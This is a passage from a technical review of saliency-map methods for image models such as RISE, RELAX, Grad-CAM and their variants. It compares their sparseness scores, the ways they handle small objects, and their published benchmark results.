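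Normalisation may partly explain the discrepancy. Score-CAM's weights are all positive and the feature maps normally contain no negative values, so its ReLU has nothing to remove. The background of a Score-CAM map can then stay above zero unless someone subtracts the minimum. The choice of images and differences between implementations could also matter.

A similar gap appears with object detectors. *G-CAME* (2023) reports that over 65% of its map's total falls inside the box, compared with 18.4% for D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors. The paper attributes the difference to a drastic reduction in noise. The gap is much smaller in the ordinary pointing game, at 98% against 86%. A high background would produce this pattern, since it lowers focus without moving the peak, but so would noise too weak to create a false peak.

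### Measurements of sparseness

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, avoid the zero-level problem by building the subtraction into their score. They first rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, then divide the maximum by the mean. Higher means sparser. These are their results for a ResNet50 trained to tell bird species apart on the CUB-200-2011 dataset:

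| Method | Maximum divided by mean |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5.28 |
| Score-CAM | 5.96 |
| RISE | 6.63 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 6.73 |
| Ablation-CAM | 8.54 |

With a common zero level, RISE maps are sparser than Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps on one network and one kind of photograph, so random masks don't always give more diffuse maps. But the sparseness score depends heavily on the single highest pixel, so a map with a narrow peak can count as sparse even if its background is uneven.

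In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) also tested RISE, with 4,000 masks, alongside Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and six other methods. They added three dummy maps that ignore the model: random numbers, an edge filter and a blurry disc in the centre. They scored all twelve with Quantus, a software toolbox for evaluating explanations, on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny images.

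Their main finding about sparseness is that the Gini index and entropy are nearly interchangeable. On ImageNet with VGG16, both scores gave the same ranking of the twelve methods. With ResNet50, the rank correlation was 0.97, which means the two rankings differed in the order of only one of the 66 pairs of methods. Reporting both scores therefore provides little more evidence than reporting one. The zero level also affects both scores in the same way.

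The largest of these benchmarks is LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It applies 20 scores to 17 methods but includes neither RISE nor RELAX. The activation-based methods Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM were significantly more complex than other methods on the Gini index, entropy and a third score that counts values above a threshold.

Klein and colleagues find this counter-intuitive because the same maps look more localised and less noisy to them. They attribute it to the scores ignoring where pixels are, so a method that marks a few hundred scattered pixels scores better than one that marks a compact patch of several thousand. The three scores almost always agreed, but that does not show that they are reliable if they share this flaw.

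### RELAX and label-free activation maps

Wickstrøm and colleagues didn't report a sparseness score for RELAX. *LaFAM*, by Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), seems to be the only published comparison that reports one alongside scores for activation-based maps. Its method averages all the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, rescales the result to between 0 and 1 and enlarges it to image size. It doesn't need a target class, so it can explain the same networks as RELAX.

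The LaFAM paper compares LaFAM with RELAX on ResNet50 versions of SimCLR and SwAV, and with Grad-CAM on a ResNet50 trained with labels. It uses 11,294 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, and 753 from PASCAL VOC. Sparseness is the map's Gini index times 100, and focus is the share of the map inside the object's outline.

| Network | Method | Sparseness, ImageNet-S | Sparseness, VOC | Focus, ImageNet-S | Focus, VOC |
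|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | RELAX | 35.26 | 36.04 | 46.19% | 38.00% |
| SimCLR | LaFAM | 49.70 | 51.00 | 53.32% | 45.67% |
| SwAV | RELAX | 31.49 | 32.36 | 42.96% | 34.18% |
| SwAV | LaFAM | 39.92 | 41.61 | 50.13% | 42.17% |
| Labelled | Grad-CAM | 42.74 | 44.39 | 50.28% | 40.44% |
| Labelled | LaFAM | 34.82 | 36.20 | 45.89% | 37.13% |

RELAX is less sparse and less focused than LaFAM in every comparison. A difference in zero level probably isn't the reason. Karjauv and Albayrak describe the rescaling only for LaFAM, but the RELAX scores are too high for unadjusted maps. In the REPEAT experiments, the similarities ranged from 0.5 to 0.84, and a map whose values all lie in that range can't have a Gini index above 0.13. The RELAX maps compared with LaFAM score between 0.31 and 0.36, so unless their similarities were far more spread out, a background level must have been subtracted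 before scoring.

The remaining explanations for the low sparseness are noise and maps that really are broad. Karjauv and Albayrak write that it indicates noticeably noisy maps, "especially for small objects". Their example images show blotchy backgrounds, and they used 2,048 masks instead of the 3,000 in the RELAX paper, which makes the sampling error about a fifth larger. But they don't break the scores down by object size, so the scores don't support the remark about small objects.

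Karjauv and Albayrak also interpret a similar score differently for their own method, LaFAM. On the labelled network LaFAM scored 34.82, slightly below RELAX on SimCLR. LaFAM has no random step and therefore no sampling noise, and they suggest that its low score reflects a broader range of learned features, which can be an advantage in scenes with several objects. They may well be right, but then a score of 35 for RELAX could mean the same thing. A map of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 has a Gini index of 0.33, so the index alone can't distinguish a RELAX map from pure noise.

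More recent work hasn't filled the gap. Dekdegue and colleagues discuss RISE in their 2026 paper on Fusion-CAM, but they don't test it or report a sparseness score for any method.

### Whether a sparser map is a better one

The argument for sparseness is that it makes maps easier for people to use. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, assumes that explanations with a few prominent features are easier to interpret and may be more informative. This is plausible, because someone checking hundreds of maps will get through them faster if each one marks a single spot, and a map that faintly highlights everything gives them little to act on. Gomez and colleagues make a similar argument but add that it still needs to be tested in experiments with users.

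A small user study in the RELAX paper gives weak evidence against favouring sparser maps. Wickstrøm and colleagues asked 13 people to choose the best explanation for each of ten photographs. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, and U-RELAX, which sets uncertain pixels to zero, received 29. Three gradient-based methods together received 21. Gradient-based methods produce sparser maps, according to Stassin and colleagues, but some participants in the RELAX study preferred RELAX because its maps followed whole objects instead of edges. The study measured preference rather than understanding, and it included no activation-based maps.

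Simple rescaling can also make a map sparser without revealing anything more about the model. Gomez and colleagues multiplied a Score-CAM map by a coefficient and applied softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each value and divides by the total. Larger coefficients concentrated the map on a smaller area, but its deletion and insertion scores stayed the same. On the toy map, a coefficient of 10 raises the Gini index from 0.016 to 0.51, and a coefficient of 20 raises it to 0.96. If the original map peaks in the wrong place, the sparser map will too, and it will look more convincing.

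A wide map is also correct for some models, such as Petsiuk and colleagues' example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. If the car covers 10% of the picture, the road covers 40%, and every pixel in both matters equally, a correct map has a Gini index of 0.5 and a focus of 20% on the car. A map of the car alone would score 0.9 and 100%, although it leaves out most of what the classifier used.

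Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* that a sparse map can also be correct, because a few distinctive parts of an object may have decided the classification. How sparse a map should be depends on the model and the image, so sparseness is useful mainly for choosing between maps that are about equally faithful.

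## Why small objects come out faint, swollen or scattered

RISE can miss an object that Grad-CAM finds. In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) show this for a photograph containing a fork. They suspect the fork is too small, because RISE's settings determine the size of the regions it can find. But they didn't test this explanation, and they picked the photograph because the methods disagreed so much on it.

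An object's small size can cause three problems. The object may be smaller than a mask cell, a larger object may affect the score much more, or the grid may be so fine that almost no mask shows the whole object. Each problem distorts the map differently, and changing the masks to fix one can make another worse.

### Objects smaller than a mask cell

Resizing a 640 by 480 photograph to 224 by 224 pixels shrinks a 32 by 32 object to about 11 by 15 pixels, an area of about 167 pixels. A nominal mask cell on a 7 by 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels, about six times as many.

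A mask that hides this object also hides much of its surroundings. The random shifts vary the surroundings from mask to mask, so with enough masks the map peaks at the centre of the object, but the shifts don't make the peak narrower. If the score rises in proportion to the object's brightness, the peak has the same shape as the correlation between background errors, which falls to one half at a distance of 26 pixels. The object then appears as a round patch about 53 pixels wide at half its peak value, with 13 times the area of the object. Even without noise and with the background level subtracted, only about 5% of the patch's total value lies on the object. Such a map counts as a hit in the pointing game but scores very badly on focus.

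If two equally important small objects are less than about 49 pixels apart, their patches also merge into a single peak halfway between them, which may lie on neither object.

Petsiuk and colleagues argue that RISE is less sensitive to object size than a method that uses patches of one fixed size. Their argument is fair for large objects, because neighbouring visible cells join into bigger patches. It doesn't extend to objects like the one above, because nothing in the masks is smaller than a cell.

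Cooper and colleagues nearly isolated this effect in a test. They generated 256 by 256 pixel images with a blurred central region, either 4 or 32 pixels across, and replaced the neural network with a program that adds up the pixel values. Each visible pixel adds to the sum whether or not the others are visible, so breaking up the region does no harm. They judged the maps from their own method better than those from RISE at both sizes, although RISE used 8,000 masks. With the default grid, RISE should turn the 4-pixel region into a patch about 60 pixels wide, and more masks would smooth that patch without narrowing it.

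Real classifiers don't respond in proportion to brightness. Sakowicz darkened 50 ImageNet photographs step by step and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough to put the correct class first in 90% of them. An object in the gradual border of a mask cell may therefore count as fully visible even though it is dimmed. This changes the shape of the patch but leaves it about as large as a cell.

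### Larger objects that dominate the score

Suppose a photograph contains a large object that raises the score by 0.8 and a small one that raises it by 0.05, and, for simplicity, that each effect depends on one cell of a 7 by 7 grid. At a keep probability of 0.5, their contrasts with the background are 0.4 and 0.025. On a colour scale running from the background to the peak, the small object reaches only a sixteenth of the way up, so it looks faint even without noise.

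With 4,000 masks, the standard error is 0.012, and the small object's contrast is only about twice that. A viewer looks at all 49 cells, so two standard errors is weaker evidence than it would be for a single cell chosen in advance. The highest of the 47 background cells is typically 0.023 above the background average, which is almost as high as the small object. The small object would score higher than every background cell in only a little more than half of runs.

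In this case, dividing by the mask sum at each pixel instead of $pN$ lowers the highest background cell to only about 0.014 above the average, using the same model runs. Quadrupling the number of masks to 16,000 while still dividing by $pN$ gives 0.012, which is hardly better.

A faithful map should give the small object a low value if the model's score depends on it sixteen times less than on the large object. The problem is that the viewer can't tell a real effect of 0.05 from chance.

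Objects compete in this way in RELAX because it has one score for the whole image. RISE explains one class at a time, which often protects small objects. In a map for "fork", a large pizza doesn't usually compete with the fork. The class probabilities add up to one, so hiding the pizza tends to raise the probability of "fork", and the pizza gets a low value. The problem returns when the photograph contains a large and a small object of the same class. Sakowicz notes that a single prominent object may then dominate the map, and points to a method called GLAS. One version of GLAS excludes the regions it has already found and searches the rest of the image again.

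### Objects that the masks rarely show whole

A finer grid produces smaller patches, but it also cuts the object into more pieces, and the model may need several pieces at once. Suppose the score is 1 if all $k$ cells of an object are visible and 0 otherwise. The chance of this is $p^k$, which is also the value of the background. If a mask shows one of the object's cells, the other $k-1$ are visible with probability $p^{k-1}$. The contrast is therefore

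$$p^{k-1} - p^k = p^{k-1}(1-p).$$

A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is also $p^k$. The earlier formula for the error at a background pixel then gives a standard error of about $\sqrt{p^{k-1}/N}$ as long as $p^k$ is small. Dividing the contrast by this error gives

$$\frac{\text{contrast}}{\text{standard error}} \approx \sqrt{N}\;p^{(k-1)/2}\,(1-p).$$

These are the results for 4,000 masks, using the full error formula:

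| Cells that must all be visible | Masks that show them all, $p$ = 0.5 | Contrast in standard errors, $p$ = 0.5 | Contrast in standard errors, $p$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 37 | 21 |
| 4 | 250 | 11 | 11 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

With 16 cells and $p$ = 0.5, about 94% of runs include no mask that shows the whole object. In the rest, one mask determines the entire map, so the map also marks everything else that mask showed. The object doesn't stand out from the other blotches scattered across the map.

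At $p$ = 0.5, each additional cell that has to be visible doubles the number of masks needed for the same ratio. A higher keep probability reduces that number. The approximate formula gives a best value of $(k-1)/(k+1)$ for $k$ cells, which is 0.6 for four cells and 0.8 for nine. For the photograph with many goldfish, however, a lower keep probability was better.

An object isn't hard to find just because it is small. In the first row of the table, the object fits into one cell, the model recognises it from that cell, and its contrast is 37 standard errors. A large object that the model recognises only as a whole is much harder to find with the same masks.

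Detecting a small object may still depend on several cells because the model relies on the object's surroundings. *Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, 2021) gives the example of a sink that an object detector locates with the help of the tap, which lies outside the sink's box. If the detector needed both, a sink that fits into one cell would behave like an object that covers two or more. A faithful map would then mark two separate places, and a viewer who expects one compact spot could easily mistake the second for noise.

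### Feature slicing and saliency misattribution

Sakowicz names two side effects of random masks that he noticed in his experiments. The first, "feature slicing", occurs when the border between two mask cells runs through something the model needs to see whole. Each part is less recognisable on its own, and a mask is less likely to show both parts than to show a feature that lies within one cell.

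He demonstrates it on a photograph of goldfish. Instead of using a regular grid, he drew the cells by hand so that each fish had its own, and made a map from 1,000 masks at a keep probability of 0.125. He then added a cell border through the fish with the highest value. Its value fell, and the second-ranked fish became the most important. When he divided that fish too, a piece of the first fish ranked highest. On a common colour scale, the last of the three maps hardly seems to contain anything important, although the photograph and the model are the same.

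The low keep probability makes the effect larger in this demonstration. A fish in one cell is visible in one mask in 8, but a fish split between two cells is whole in only one in 64. At $p$ = 0.5, the drop would be from a half to a quarter.

RISE reduces the effect by shifting the grid at random, so that no fish is cut in every mask. Small objects are also cut less often than large ones. If the borders were sharp, the 11 by 15 pixel object would be left uncut in about 41% of the random positions of a 7 by 7 grid, but in only about 4% of those of a 14 by 14 grid. Slicing therefore mostly affects objects about as large as a cell or larger, and a finer grid extends it to small ones.

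In "saliency misattribution", part of the image is assigned saliency for a score that something else produced, because both were visible at the same time. Sakowicz's example is a picture divided into three cells, with a dog at the top, a cat at the bottom right and nothing relevant at the bottom left. As the keep probability rises to 0.9, the empty cell's saliency for "dog" approaches that of the dog's cell. The cat's cell stays low because showing the cat reduces the probability of "dog".

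The effect in Sakowicz's three-cell example is the background level found in every RISE map, and more masks don't remove it. He writes that the effect diminishes with more masks, but that is true of sampling noise, the credit a cell receives because it happened to be visible in unusually many high-scoring masks. If the dog increases the score from 0.1 to 0.9, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the background from 0.5 to 0.82 and cuts the contrast from 0.4 to 0.08, so noise hides the dog more easily.

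A high keep probability can also break up the map of a single object. In Sakowicz's map for a bull mastiff, the eyes and snout came out as the least important area. The model also associates a short face with pugs and Shih Tzus, so when most of the dog is already visible, showing the face can lower the probability of "bull mastiff". The dark area over the face may therefore correctly describe how the score responds to it. But it would be misleading to read it as showing that the face is dispensable, since Sakowicz's other results suggest that the model can't recognise the breed with confidence without it.

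### Results by grid size and number of objects

Sakowicz compared RISE with his own version, VRISE, which uses irregular mask cells. One of his experiments covers four grid sizes on 200 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet50 and 4,000 masks per map. These are the shares of hits in the pointing game:

| Grid | RISE, $p$ = 0.25 | VRISE, $p$ = 0.25 | RISE, $p$ = 0.5 | VRISE, $p$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
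| 4 × 4 | 77.3% | 81.2% | 71.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 78.9% | 80.7% |
| 7 × 7 | 88.7% | 87.7% | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| 9 × 9 | 90.3% | 87.3% | 85.9% | 83.5% |

RISE improves with every step to a finer grid, although the last step adds little. Its deletion and insertion scores improve too. At $p$ = 0.5, insertion rises from 0.628 on the coarsest grid to 0.661 on the finest, but the standard deviation between runs also nearly doubles, from 0.015 to 0.028, so individual maps become less repeatable.

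These results suggest that ImageNet classifiers rarely need the whole object to be visible. The average box in the full ImageNet validation set covers 42% of the picture, or about 34 cells of a 9 by 9 grid. If the model needed all 34 cells visible at once, RISE would detect almost nothing at $p$ = 0.25, yet it scores best at that setting. The calculation with $k$ cells describes a worst case that may apply to some small objects, but there is no reason to assume it applies to all of them.

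Sakowicz also ran both methods on all 50,000 photographs of the validation set and sorted the results by the number of objects. These are the figures for ResNet50 with a 7 by 7 grid, 8,000 masks and $p$ = 0.5:

| Objects in the photograph | Average area of one box | Area of all boxes together | RISE, pointing game | VRISE, pointing game | RISE, deletion | VRISE, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
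| 1 | 48.7% | 48.7% | 88.7% | 87.4% | 0.096 | 0.089 |
| 2 to 4 | 22.0% | 43.1% | 84.6% | 83.5% | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| 5 or more | 7.8% | 42.2% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 0.132 | 0.121 |

Hits become rarer as the number of objects grows. Sakowicz finds this almost paradoxical, because hitting any one of the objects counts. He attributes it to the boxes covering slightly less of the picture in total, but their share falls only from 48.7% to 42.2%. Merging patches could be another reason, since the highest point may then lie between two objects.

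Deletion scores also get worse when a photograph contains several objects of the same class, but this is weak evidence that the maps are worse. If there are seven goldfish, the classifier's confidence stays high until most of them have been removed, so even a perfect map would score worse than it would with one goldfish.

The table does not isolate the effect of object size, because the photographs differ in the number of objects and the size of the objects changes with it. Even in the last row, the average box is equivalent to a square of about 62 by 62 pixels on the network's input, nearly four mask cells. That is 23 times the area of the 11 by 15 pixel object. Measuring the effect of size would require comparing photographs with a single object each, grouped by the object's area.

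### How activation-based maps lose small objects

Grad-CAM also turns a small object into a patch much larger than the object, because it enlarges a coarse grid. If the network's last layer no longer holds enough information about the object, the map shows nothing at that location, and enlarging the grid can't recover the missing information.

In *MFPP*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) observed that Grad-CAM located a banana and some skiers but marked areas extending far beyond them. They found this weakness clearest in a photograph of goldfish, which contains many tiny objects of the same class.

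A large object can make a small one in the same photograph look faint on Grad-CAM's colour scale, but Grad-CAM uses no random masks, so there is no mask noise to hide the small object. This may be why Grad-CAM found the fork that RISE missed. Running RISE again with new masks would have helped to check this. If the fork had appeared in only some runs, noise would be the likely reason RISE missed it. If it had been missing every time, the model's score may have depended very little on the fork when the masks hid other parts of the scene.

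### Finer grids and mixed grid sizes

The simplest change to the masks is a finer grid. For the 11 by 15 pixel object, these are the effects of halving the cells twice:

| Grid | Width of a cell | Width of the patch at half height | Cells the object touches, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 37 pixels | 53 pixels | 1.8 |
| 14 × 14 | 17 pixels | 25 pixels | 3.1 |
| 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 12 pixels | 6.6 |

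On the finest of these grids, the patch is about as large as the object. But the model may need to see every cell the object touches, which is about two, three and seven cells on the successive grids. In that case, with 4,000 masks at $p$ = 0.5, the contrast falls from about 22 standard errors to 16 and then to 4. The highest noise value among the 784 cells of the 28 by 28 grid is typically about 3.2 standard errors, so the object would barely stand out. Restoring the contrast to about 22 standard errors on that grid would take 32 times as many masks, or 128,000.

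A 14 by 14 grid looks like a reasonable compromise for an object of this size, provided nothing larger dominates the score. It halves the patch width and keeps the object well above the noise. In Sakowicz's experience, grids finer than 12 by 12 need more than 10,000 masks, so 4,000 would probably be too few for many real photographs.

Nobody knows the size of the important regions in advance, so it makes sense to combine masks with several cell sizes. An object then has a good chance of fitting into roughly one cell at one of the sizes. However, each size gets only part of the masks. If 4,000 masks are divided equally among five sizes, each size gets 800, and its error is 2.2 times as large as it would be with all 4,000. The coarse masks also still add wide patches to the result.

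Few studies seem to have measured the effect of plain grids of mixed sizes. In 2025, Andres and Del Ser still listed random masks at several resolutions as future work. Most of the evidence comes from methods that also change the shape of the cells.

### Voronoi cells

VRISE replaces the square cells with Voronoi cells. It scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the cell of the nearest point. In his main experiments, Sakowicz used 1,000 different diagrams per map so that the cell borders would vary from mask to mask. He blurs the borders afterwards because interpolation works only for a regular grid.

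The irregular cells help when they are large. With 16 cells, VRISE scored 4 to 5 percentage points more hits than RISE (first table of results). The gain disappears as the cells get smaller, and with the usual 49 cells VRISE has fewer hits than RISE. Its scores on the full validation set are slightly better for both deletion (0.092 against 0.099 for ResNet50) and insertion (0.666 against 0.658). A finer square grid is more useful for finding small objects, since RISE on a 9 by 9 grid has more hits than VRISE at any of the four cell sizes.

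VRISE needs at least about 100 diagrams to match the quality of RISE, and Sakowicz recommends 500. Drawing and blurring them takes extra time, and he considers the method uncompetitive where speed matters.

An accidental finding about blur may be more useful than VRISE's Voronoi cells. VRISE lets the user set the blur strength separately, whereas in RISE it depends on cell size. In a search over 2,352 combinations of settings, weaker blur than RISE's improved the maps and made far more difference than the Voronoi shapes. However, the search used only two photographs, which Sakowicz later found weren't very representative. He suggests testing ordinary RISE grids with adjustable blur, which would be much simpler than VRISE.

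### Masks cut along the image

Another way to avoid slicing is to make the cells follow the contents of the picture. Yang and colleagues' method, MFPP, uses the SLIC algorithm to divide the image into segments of similar colour, then shows and hides whole segments at random. It does this at five scales, with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 segments. On a 224-pixel image, the average segment has about 1,000 pixels at the coarsest scale, like a cell of the 7 by 7 grid, and 63 at the finest. The small object has 167 pixels, which is between the average segment sizes for the 200- and 400-segment scales. If its colour differs from the background, it could come close to filling a single segment at one of those scales.

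MFPP uses 20,000 masks, or 4,000 in a faster version. Yang and colleagues report that it correctly found most of the fish in the goldfish photograph. They also measured how different settings affected hits in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC. Adding scales helped at first, then made the results worse. Very small or very large segments also made them worse. One would expect this if a better fit improves the results but spreading the masks too thinly adds noise, though Yang and colleagues don't test that explanation.

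In *D-CRISP* (2025), Andres and Del Ser mix segment masks with ordinary random ones. They work with object detectors, which find and label every object in an image. Their baselines include D-RISE and D-MFPP, the version of MFPP for detectors. They tested all of them on the 5,000 photographs of the COCO validation set, first with 5,000 masks and then with 500:

| Method | Pointing game, 5,000 masks | Pointing game, 500 masks | Deletion, 5,000 masks | Deletion, 500 masks |
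|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 91.1% | 73.6% | 0.228 | 0.255 |
| D-MFPP | 98.4% | 96.8% | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| D-CRISP, 25% random masks | 97.4% | 91.5% | 0.119 | 0.139 |

D-MFPP still beats D-RISE on both scores with a tenth of the masks. Andres and Del Ser attribute this to segments adapting to the scene. That is probably part of the reason, but their D-RISE masks use a 16 by 16 grid (256 cells), while three of D-MFPP's five scales have 200 segments or fewer. Larger cells need fewer masks whatever their shape. A fair test of the shapes would compare segments with square grids of the same five sizes.

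Segment masks can also fail, especially with small objects, when the algorithm puts an object and its surroundings into one segment, because no mask can then separate them. In Andres and Del Ser's examples of a chair and a computer mouse, the segment-based methods tended to mark too much of the surroundings. In another photograph, where the detector found a person reflected in a mirror, these methods marked the whole mirror, although the person covered less than about 30% of it. D-RISE mainly marked the person's head. Random masks can separate such regions because their borders do not follow the edges in the image, which is why D-CRISP keeps some of them. In the group with the smallest objects, however, D-CRISP's deletion score was practically the same as D-MFPP's.

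Computing time is the other reason for mixing. Andres and Del Ser needed about 78 seconds to generate 5,000 random masks, but could then reuse them for every image. Segment masks, like masks made from feature maps, have to be made again for each new image.

### Searching from coarse to fine

All of these methods spend most of their masks on regions that turn out not to matter. Cooper and colleagues' method, HiPe (hierarchical perturbation), tries to avoid this by looking closely only where a rough search has found something:

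1. Divide the image into a coarse grid, 8 by 8 for a 224-pixel image. Cover overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells one at a time, painting each block in its own average colour.
2. If the score drops, add the size of the drop to the map at that block.
3. Keep the regions whose value is at least halfway between the lowest and the highest value in the map. Halve the cells and repeat the search inside those regions, until the blocks are only a few pixels wide or no region remains.

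HiPe's procedure isn't random, so it doesn't produce speckle. A map takes just under a second, compared with 24 to 26 seconds for RISE, and overall quality is about the same. With ResNet50 on COCO, Cooper and colleagues report 54.6% of hits for HiPe and 55.6% for RISE. HiPe was better on insertion (0.68 against 0.65) and slightly worse on deletion (0.43 against 0.40, where lower is better).

The HiPe paper claims that the method performs well on important regions of all sizes. This is plausible for a small object alone in the image, because the search quickly narrows to it and ends with a patch of nearly the right size. It doesn't follow for a small object next to a large one. If covering the large object lowers the score by 0.8 and covering the small one lowers it by 0.05, the small object falls far short of the halfway mark, so HiPe never examines it more closely and it stays in the map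 as a faint, coarse patch.

HiPe also covers only one place at a time, so it misses objects that can substitute for each other. Cooper and colleagues mention a microwave and an oven whose combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. In the photograph of many goldfish, covering one fish would hardly change the score, so the search might discard all of them in the first round. RISE can detect such combinations because its masks hide several places at once.

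Hierarchical searches for object detectors, such as BODEM, repeat the forward passes at every level, and Andres and Del Ser consider the extra time a drawback. Vasu and Long (2020), in *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations*, compromise by choosing masks adaptively over several rounds. Any adaptive search can miss a small object if the first round is too noisy or too coarse to detect it, because the later masks then concentrate elsewhere in the image.

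## Comparisons on image classifiers and learned representations

Calculations can show how random masks might fail, but measuring how often they fail on real photographs requires testing both kinds of method on the same network and images. Petsiuk and colleagues published the first such tests of RISE in 2018. RISE scored better than Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion but worse than CAM in the pointing game.

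### The results in the RISE paper

The deletion and insertion tests used the ImageNet validation set, and each map explained the network's most probable class:

| Method | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet50, insertion | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
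| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE has the best value in every column. Its smallest lead, over LIME on VGG16 deletion, is 0.003, which is hardly larger than the standard deviation of RISE's score between runs (0.0025).

The deletion test may favour RISE because it replaces pixels with a constant, much as RISE's masks do. But RISE also leads on insertion, which starts from a blurred copy of the image, so the shared constant fill can't explain the whole advantage. Brunke and colleagues point out that the blur in the RISE paper, which has a standard deviation of 5 pixels, can leave the class probability well above zero before the test restores any pixels. All methods start from this same raised probability, which probably narrows the gaps between them.

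In the pointing game with ResNet50, RISE scored 88.9% on PASCAL VOC and 55.6% on COCO, while CAM scored 90.6% and 58.4%. With VGG16, RISE had the highest score on both datasets, at 87.3% and 50.7%. The next-best method, a version of Excitation Backprop, scored 80.0% and 49.6%. However, the VGG16 comparison included no activation-based map. CAM doesn't work on that architecture, and Petsiuk and colleagues took the competing scores from an earlier paper instead of running Grad-CAM.

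These results are compatible because the pointing game uses only the highest-valued pixel. The photographs and the networks' training also differed.

### Small objects in the pointing game

A year later, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) reran the pointing game with a single software library for all methods, including Grad-CAM, on all 4,952 VOC test images and about 50,000 from COCO. It also reported separate scores for the "difficult" images, in which the category covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present.

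| Network and dataset | RISE, all | RISE, difficult | Drop | Grad-CAM, all | Grad-CAM, difficult | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 86.9% | 75.1% | 11.8 | 86.6% | 74.0% | 12.6 |
| ResNet50, VOC | 86.4% | 78.8% | 7.6 | 90.4% | 82.3% | 8.1 |
| VGG16, COCO | 50.8% | 45.3% | 5.5 | 54.2% | 49.0% | 5.2 |
| ResNet50, COCO | 54.7% | 50.0% | 4.7 | 57.3% | 52.3% | 5.0 |

With Grad-CAM in the comparison, RISE no longer has the highest score for VGG16 on COCO. Its score for ResNet50 on VOC is 2.5 points lower than in the original paper, even though both scores are averages over three runs. Differences between implementations can therefore be nearly as large as differences between methods.

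RISE's accuracy drops slightly less than Grad-CAM's on the difficult images in three of the four comparisons. If random masks had a special weakness for small objects, it should drop clearly more. The difficult subset tests localisation, because the accuracy of always pointing at the centre falls from 69.6% to 42.4% on VOC.

But objects in the "difficult" subset aren't necessarily tiny. A quarter of a 224-by-224-pixel image is a 112-by-112-pixel square, or about 12 nominal mask cells. That is about 75 times the area of the 11-by-15-pixel object from the earlier calculations. The subset may contain many objects that small, but the scores don't separate them from larger ones. A map can also score a hit when the patch around its peak is many times larger than the object.

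Similar drops could also mean that both methods have the same trouble with small objects. On ResNet50, both use a 7 by 7 grid. Jalwana and colleagues report the same Grad-CAM scores to the decimal, so they probably ran the same test. Their higher-resolution activation-based method reached 69.9% on COCO with ResNet50, 15 points above RISE, which suggests that the coarse grid causes many of the misses by both RISE and Grad-CAM. With VGG16, its lead over RISE is less than five points.

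Fong and colleagues also tested their own method, which doesn't use random masks. For a fixed area, such as 5% of the image, it searches for the smooth mask of that size that keeps the class score highest when everything else is blurred. The search takes 1,600 steps per area and needs the network's gradients. For the pointing game, they added up the masks for four areas and blurred the sum.

On the full datasets, this method scored between 0.7 and 2.5 percentage points higher than RISE. On the difficult VOC images with ResNet50, it scored 78.7% and RISE scored 78.8%. Since replacing random masks with optimised ones improved the scores so little, sampling noise probably causes few of RISE's misses in this game. This evidence is indirect, because the final blur could also move the peak off a small object.

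### RELAX and its baselines

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested RELAX on ResNet50 models trained with labels, SimCLR and SwAV. They compared it only with gradient methods, which they had to adapt because a representation has many outputs instead of one. The basic method computes a gradient map for every entry of the representation and averages the maps. A second version also averages over noisy copies of the image, and a third discards negative gradients during backpropagation.

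RELAX beat all three on every score. The table shows the best of the three next to RELAX:

| Network and dataset | Pointing game, best gradient map | Pointing game, RELAX | Relevance rank accuracy, best gradient map | Relevance rank accuracy, RELAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, VOC | 67.1% | 72.6% | 46.8% | 56.4% |
| SimCLR, VOC | 60.1% | 68.7% | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| SwAV, VOC | 60.0% | 67.8% | 40.9% | 52.4% |
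| Labelled, COCO | 82.9% | 86.6% | 59.8% | 70.2% |
| SimCLR, COCO | 75.9% | 85.2% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| SwAV, COCO | 76.4% | 84.7% | 53.4% | 69.1% |

RELAX scores higher on COCO than on VOC, whereas RISE scores much lower on COCO. This is probably because the RELAX tests merge all the annotated objects in an image into one region, and COCO images contain many objects. The RELAX scores therefore can't be compared with the RISE scores. They are also weak evidence of how well RELAX handles small objects, because a map can miss every small object and still score a hit on a large one.

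The gradient maps also seem to be weak baselines. A map of random numbers has a relevance rank accuracy equal to the share of the image that the region covers. On the two networks trained without labels, all three gradient methods scored between 40.6% and 41.2% on VOC and between 53.0% and 53.6% on COCO. Scores this close together suggest these maps were hardly better than random on this measure.

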